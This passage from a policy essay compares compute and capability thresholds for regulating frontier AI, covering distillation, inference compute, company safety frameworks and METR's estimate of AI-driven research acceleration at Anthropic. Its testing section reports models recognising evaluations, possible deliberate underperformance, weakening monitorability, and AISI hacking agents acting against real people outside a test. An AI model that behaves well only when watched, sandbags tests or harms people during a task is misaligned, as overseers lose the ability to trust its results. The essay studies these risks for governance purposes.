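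Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit lab, made a broader objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk changes too much for a fixed number to be useful, and that thresholds ignore ways of improving a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds, which is to identify the models that deserve a closer look, even if some models above the threshold are safe and some below it are dangerous.

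Erben and colleagues also want regulators to use compute to find the ten to twenty most advanced models, and to stop using it to track a fixed level of capability. They point out that developers have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger training runs, so the most capable models still come from the largest runs.

The disagreement is therefore about what the regulator wants the threshold to do. A threshold near the top of the compute range gives early warning of a new ability even as efficiency improves. But it fails as a way to oversee every model with that ability as soon as a model trained with less compute catches up.

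Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is strong at hacking, illustrates the second case. It has about 40 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold only after nearly 42 trillion tokens, more than the known token count of any model above. Reinforcement learning may have taken it over the threshold, but Z.ai's choice of a sparse model would have delayed that.

Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds could stop working altogether if developers kept the same base model and improved it through post-training that used little compute. Capability would then rise while compute stayed almost constant. They saw no sign of this in 2025. GLM-5.3 now looks like a partial example, because Z.ai says the model gained its hacking ability in post-training. How strong an example it is depends on how much compute the post-training took.

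### Compute that the count misses

Other objections concern compute that improves a model but isn't counted in its total. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described how developers no longer divided training simply into pre-training and post-training.

When a developer distils a small model from a larger one, most rules count only the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from a much larger model, Behemoth. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and would need about 98 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, while Behemoth has 288 billion and would cross it after about 6 trillion. A company could therefore keep the large model private and release a distilled one that has much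 of its ability but stays under the threshold.

Lawmakers can write rules that account for distillation and synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The EU's definition includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Biden's order left out. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding synthetic text that a developer could reuse for other models, because they think it resembles ordinary training data and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had written it. Their approach would be simpler to enforce than the EU's, but it would leave more of the compute behind a model uncounted.

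Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because a threshold counts its compute the same as pre-training compute even though it can improve a model much more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. The reasoning training that probably accounts for much of the difference took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

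One alternative is "effective compute", which would give more weight to operations that improve a model more. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Nobody yet knows how to compare an operation spent on reinforcement learning with one spent on pre-training, so a weighted total would involve a lot of guesswork and companies could easily dispute it. Transformer suggests a cruder solution, requiring tests of any model that crosses a compute threshold or has abilities similar to those of models above it. California's SB 1047 contained a version of this at one stage.

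Compute used after release is harder to deal with. A user can let a model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, or connect it to tools such as a code editor. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom did not cover this inference compute. As an illustration, the study suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer.

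I don't think a training threshold can fully answer this objection, because users decide how much compute to use when running the model, after the developer has counted the training compute.

 

A regulator's best option is to require tests with generous inference budgets and realistic tools, so that the results show what a determined user could get out of the model.

### Thresholds as a filter

Most defenders of thresholds accept these limits and reply that compute should decide only which models get tested. Transformer describes a two-stage system in which every developer above the threshold has to test its model for dangerous abilities, and any restrictions depend on the results. Without the threshold, a government would have to either test nobody or make every startup run expensive evaluations, including thousands on models that obviously lack such abilities.

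The alternatives to compute as a first-stage filter have drawbacks. The number of users is a good indicator of how far the effects of a failure would spread, but nobody knows it until after release. Tested ability is a better guide to danger than compute, but the filter is meant to limit how many models need testing. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and want a procedure for updating it.

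*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, reached a similar conclusion. It found compute to be the most attractive of the thresholds based on the cost of building a model, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 partly follows this advice by combining compute with revenue. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's model is.

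The filter argument works against the complaint that many large models are harmless, because including one only leads to an unnecessary round of tests. It works less well against the complaint that some dangerous models fall below the threshold, because nobody has to test those. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models individually. But to designate a model like GLM-5.3, the Commission would first have to notice it, and would probably rely on tests that someone else had chosen to run.

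### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, and Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and that developers would divide this between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast of the cumulative number of models by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

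| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning made the forecast in April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the count would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but inside the interval. The method's intervals also contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, although some of these intervals were wide.

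Nobody can make a firm count for late 2026, because the developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their training compute. The forecast is uncertain too. Erben and colleagues' own projection of the number of models above 10^25, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

A regulator could have to deal with more or fewer models than the number counted above the threshold. Kumar and Manning's count includes models that no company offers in Europe, and image and video generators that the EU might not treat as general-purpose. It leaves out models that other companies have modified heavily enough to count as new ones, and it misses some others because the database they used includes only notable models.

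Even the median, 77 models, would be a heavy load for the EU. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so that would be about two models per staff member.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far could keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is right, that threshold would now be at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered. But developers couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when their models were finished, and a company could raise it for everyone by announcing a very large run.

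Erben and colleagues recommend a simpler change, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The Commission can change the figure, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. A higher threshold would let a small staff concentrate on the largest closed models. It would also leave the best open-weight models further below the threshold, since Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to cross 10^26, ten times as many as Kimi K2 used.

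## Would capability thresholds work better?

A capability threshold triggers extra duties once tests show, or cannot rule out, that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of its size or training compute. GLM-5.3, which may have stayed below the EU's compute threshold because it is so sparse, would trigger extra duties for its hacking ability alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds of this kind in their safety policies.

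### From a named danger to a duty

A developer starts by naming an ability it considers dangerous. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The developer then needs proxy tests for the ability, because it can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave people without specialist training up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had the model.

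Testers try to get the best performance out of the model. They usually give it useful tools and many attempts, and use a version without the training to refuse harmful requests.

In the Opus 4 trial, the internet group's plans scored 25 percent on average and the plans written with the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had calculated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The model was only slightly below that limit, and each average had a margin of error of 13 points.

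The last step is the duty to add protections. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had the ability, so it released the model with the protections meant for models that have it. These include stronger security against theft of the weights and filters that block dangerous answers about weapons.

Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. The table compares those for AI that speeds up AI research, which worries companies partly because it could bring on the other dangers sooner. The OpenAI entry comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entry from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

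| Company | What crosses the line | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Pursues ambitious security projects, logs and monitors all critical AI development, reports on the risks |
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | At "High", tightens security. At "Critical", halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
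| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates. At a higher level, it could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Protects the weights more strongly and reviews the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", which leaves the company to decide how much acceleration is enough. Events in 2026 showed that Anthropic's threshold also leaves plenty of room for judgment, even though a doubling looks more exact.

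### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Its example is a normal year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while compute keeps growing as before:

```
normal year:    3 (compute) × 3 (algorithms)   = 9
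doubled pace:   9 × 9                          = 81
compute gives:  3, so algorithms must give 81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3
```

Algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimated that researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

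A company can therefore be well below the threshold even if AI has doubled its researchers' productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merged per day. Others at METR, the non-profit evaluator where Kwa and Cotra work, disagree with this estimate.

METR also examined the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

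METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

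METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders can therefore check the index but not the rest of the case.

The rule and the index leave several choices open, and each can move the answer to the other side of 2:

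- *The models included.* The estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and about 1.9 with them. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers count. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
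- *The baseline.* Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If the fastest stretch was 20 percent quicker than that average, 1.9 becomes about 1.6.
- *The cause.* It only has to be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
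- *The timing.* The threshold is met if Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.

Within about three months, people who had read the same policy and had overlapping data reached different conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research has sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | The private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, and exceeding 2 is plausible |
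| 2 November | Anthropic's share prospectus, first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The pace has probably doubled, and Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra, without access to the redacted evidence | Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
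| 10 November | The prospectus, second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

Some of the movement reflects new data, since Anthropic had stronger internal models by the autumn. But the August disagreement was about the same figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

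In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. There is good reason to allow this because benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened, so a rule that waited for them would always be late. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

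The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the decision. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that it had crossed its own danger threshold while preparing to sell shares. But a warning in a prospectus also protects the company against later lawsuits, and investors might see the news as a sign of strength.

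It isn't clear how much the decision changes. The policy requires an outside review when Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Anthropic now says that it has met the threshold as a company but that its newest released model has not, so it is up to Anthropic to interpret whether any existing model triggers the review.

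### How tests go wrong

#### Running out of difficulty

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic reported in a system card that all its tests of AI research skill were close to saturated, according to a thread shared by the LessWrong user wunan. Developers then have to rely on softer evidence, such as asking staff how much AI helps them. In the same card, heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and an average of more than three.

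People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

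Controlled experiments are also getting harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its programming study, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included those who would have gained most from it, so the estimated gain came out too low. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

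#### Missing an ability that is there

A model may do poorly on a capability test because it is weak or because the testing was poor. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, did far better at hacking when testers let it use more tokens. techUK, a British trade association, notes in its summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that "scaffolding", the software and tools built around a model, remains a key factor in what the best systems can do. A criminal group that works on a model for longer than the testers did may therefore find abilities the testers missed.

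Developers usually add a safety margin to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each actual threshold, so that a model triggers a warning before it has the dangerous ability. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, treated a model as safe under ordinary protections only if it was far enough from the thresholds. The company repeated the full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated. Margins help most when ability rises smoothly, and less when it jumps, as hacking ability did in April 2026.

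#### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests assume that the model is performing as well as it can. Many models now produce reasoning text that mentions the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases in one alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves when it could do something it shouldn't.

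A model's ability to recognise tests most undermines tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass them. It matters for capability tests if the model then performs badly on purpose, and the 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did this. Testers look for deliberate failure mainly by reading the model's reasoning and actions, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

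Anthropic's policy recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in a risk assessment once those systems do much of the research behind it. The company plans to supplement its tests by studying its models' inner workings, and to run adversarial exercises to check whether its auditing methods would catch a problem.

#### Results that come late and expire early

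A capability threshold can't be applied until there is a model to test. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but much of a model's skill may develop during post-training, as Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability did. Companies also use new models internally before selling them, so a model that speeds up AI research would start to have that effect before its release. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind.

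Test results can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model and the software around it. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if any of those assumptions fails, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. AISI already tests leading systems both before and after deployment, according to the UK government.

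Capability thresholds are harder to apply to open-weight models. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that testing a released model reveals little about the versions other people will make from it. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Testing only the original model, with its safeguards in place, will underestimate what people can do with it. Testing it without its refusals addresses this problem, but doesn't account for later training that adds new skills.

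#### Cost and accidents

The computing needed to test a model's capabilities is often cheap. At Kimi K3's prices, the output tokens for Artificial Analysis's full set of general benchmarks cost about $2,000. Skilled labor is the larger expense. METR's assessment of one threshold at one company took roughly 27 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing the 77 models forecast to be above the EU's compute line by the end of 2026 would take about 2,100 person-weeks, more than the Commission's evaluation unit can work in a year. Most models would need less time, since METR examined a whole company.

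Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute stopped its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and that it could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October. Testers can't avoid this risk simply by making every test artificial, because realistic tests give better answers.

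#### Developers as their own judges

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust receive the report afterwards, and must approve it only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

A developer can also change its thresholds, or what it commits to do when a model crosses them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the May version. Semafor reported that the February version dropped a pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless the company could be sure the model would be safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, replies that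 Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar ones.

Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. That may be a sensible policy for one company, but it means that crossing a threshold no longer has a fixed consequence, which was the main appeal of thresholds.

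Outside testers are the obvious remedy, and METR's work shows that they are useful but limited. METR told the public that Anthropic's August wording understated the acceleration, which nobody else could have done. But Anthropic decided what access METR had and what it could publish. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess models, propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches current best practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The group considers the top two levels not yet technically feasible.

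### Capability in law

The EU's AI Act formally uses a capability threshold already. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer above that threshold can try to show that its model is an exception, and a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to models below it that should also be designated.

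Unlike the companies' thresholds, this definition changes as the best models improve. A model that matches the best models of six months ago may fall outside it, however dangerous its abilities. Open-weight models have trailed the best models in hacking by about six months, so the Commission might have to rely on the Act's other criteria, such as a model's reach, to designate an open-weight model.

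The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses thresholds closer to those of the companies. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to set risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must define the tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that their models haven't reached, leave a safety margin and, in most cases, use independent evaluators. The Code is voluntary, and the developers still write the tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

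California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it doesn't prescribe any thresholds itself.

American proposals in the autumn of 2026 would have given outsiders more power over these judgments. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the waiting period depends on capability, someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and the evaluators inside the company would be best placed to decide.

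A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker. According to The Next Web, it would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to meet with evidence like METR's, which had a central estimate at the threshold and a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

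### Revenue, spending, users and two-stage rules

Lawmakers can also avoid measuring the model and look at the company or its customers.

| Line | What it catches | What it misses | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Young companies and non-profits with strong models | Before training |
| Spending on AI research | The companies most likely to reach the frontier, including their internal models | Cheap models that copy the frontier | Before training |
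| Number of users | Harms that grow with reach, such as persuasion | Internal models, and misuse by a few people | Months after release |
| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities the tests don't cover or draw out | Late in training and afterwards |
| Compute first, then tests | Dangerous models above the compute line | Dangerous models below it | Notice before training, duties after tests |

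Revenue is easy to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and often to shareholders. But a rule based on revenue alone could cover a retailer that trains a modest chatbot and exempt a start-up with one of the best models.

Dean Ball, who had argued against compute thresholds in 2024, proposed with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in 2025 that regulation should cover companies according to their annual spending on AI research and development. This suits risks that come from the company as a whole. Anthropic's threshold for faster progress, for example, is about a company, so a rule triggered by a particular model handles it badly. But a spending rule also covers everything a large company does, including harmless models, and it could miss capable models from companies that spend less. Z.ai could build GLM-5.3 while spending far less than its American rivals. Companies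 can also shift costs between categories or subsidiaries, so a regulator would need accounting rules for what counts as AI research.

The AI Act already uses a user threshold, presuming that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a closed model can count its users exactly, but nobody knows how many people run a downloaded model. A user threshold would also have missed the Claude models that Anthropic was using for its own research.

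A two-stage rule need not rely on compute alone to select models for testing. Toh and Jain rank the available measures by accuracy and cost, with training compute lowest, general benchmarks in the middle and tests for dangerous abilities highest. They would classify a model by whichever measure puts it in the highest category, so compute could raise its classification but never lower it.

A regulator could therefore also select any model that scores near the frontier on general benchmarks. Running the benchmarks costs a few thousand dollars per model at Kimi K3's prices, and outsiders can do it for any model they can download or buy access to, without waiting for the developer's compute figures. This check would probably have identified GLM-5.3 within days of its release, but not before.

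Developers could try to stay under a benchmark threshold by making a model underperform on the chosen tests, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and change them often. General benchmarks would also miss protein models, so biology would need its own initial screening rule, such as the lower compute threshold in Biden's order or a rule based on whether the training data included dangerous viruses.
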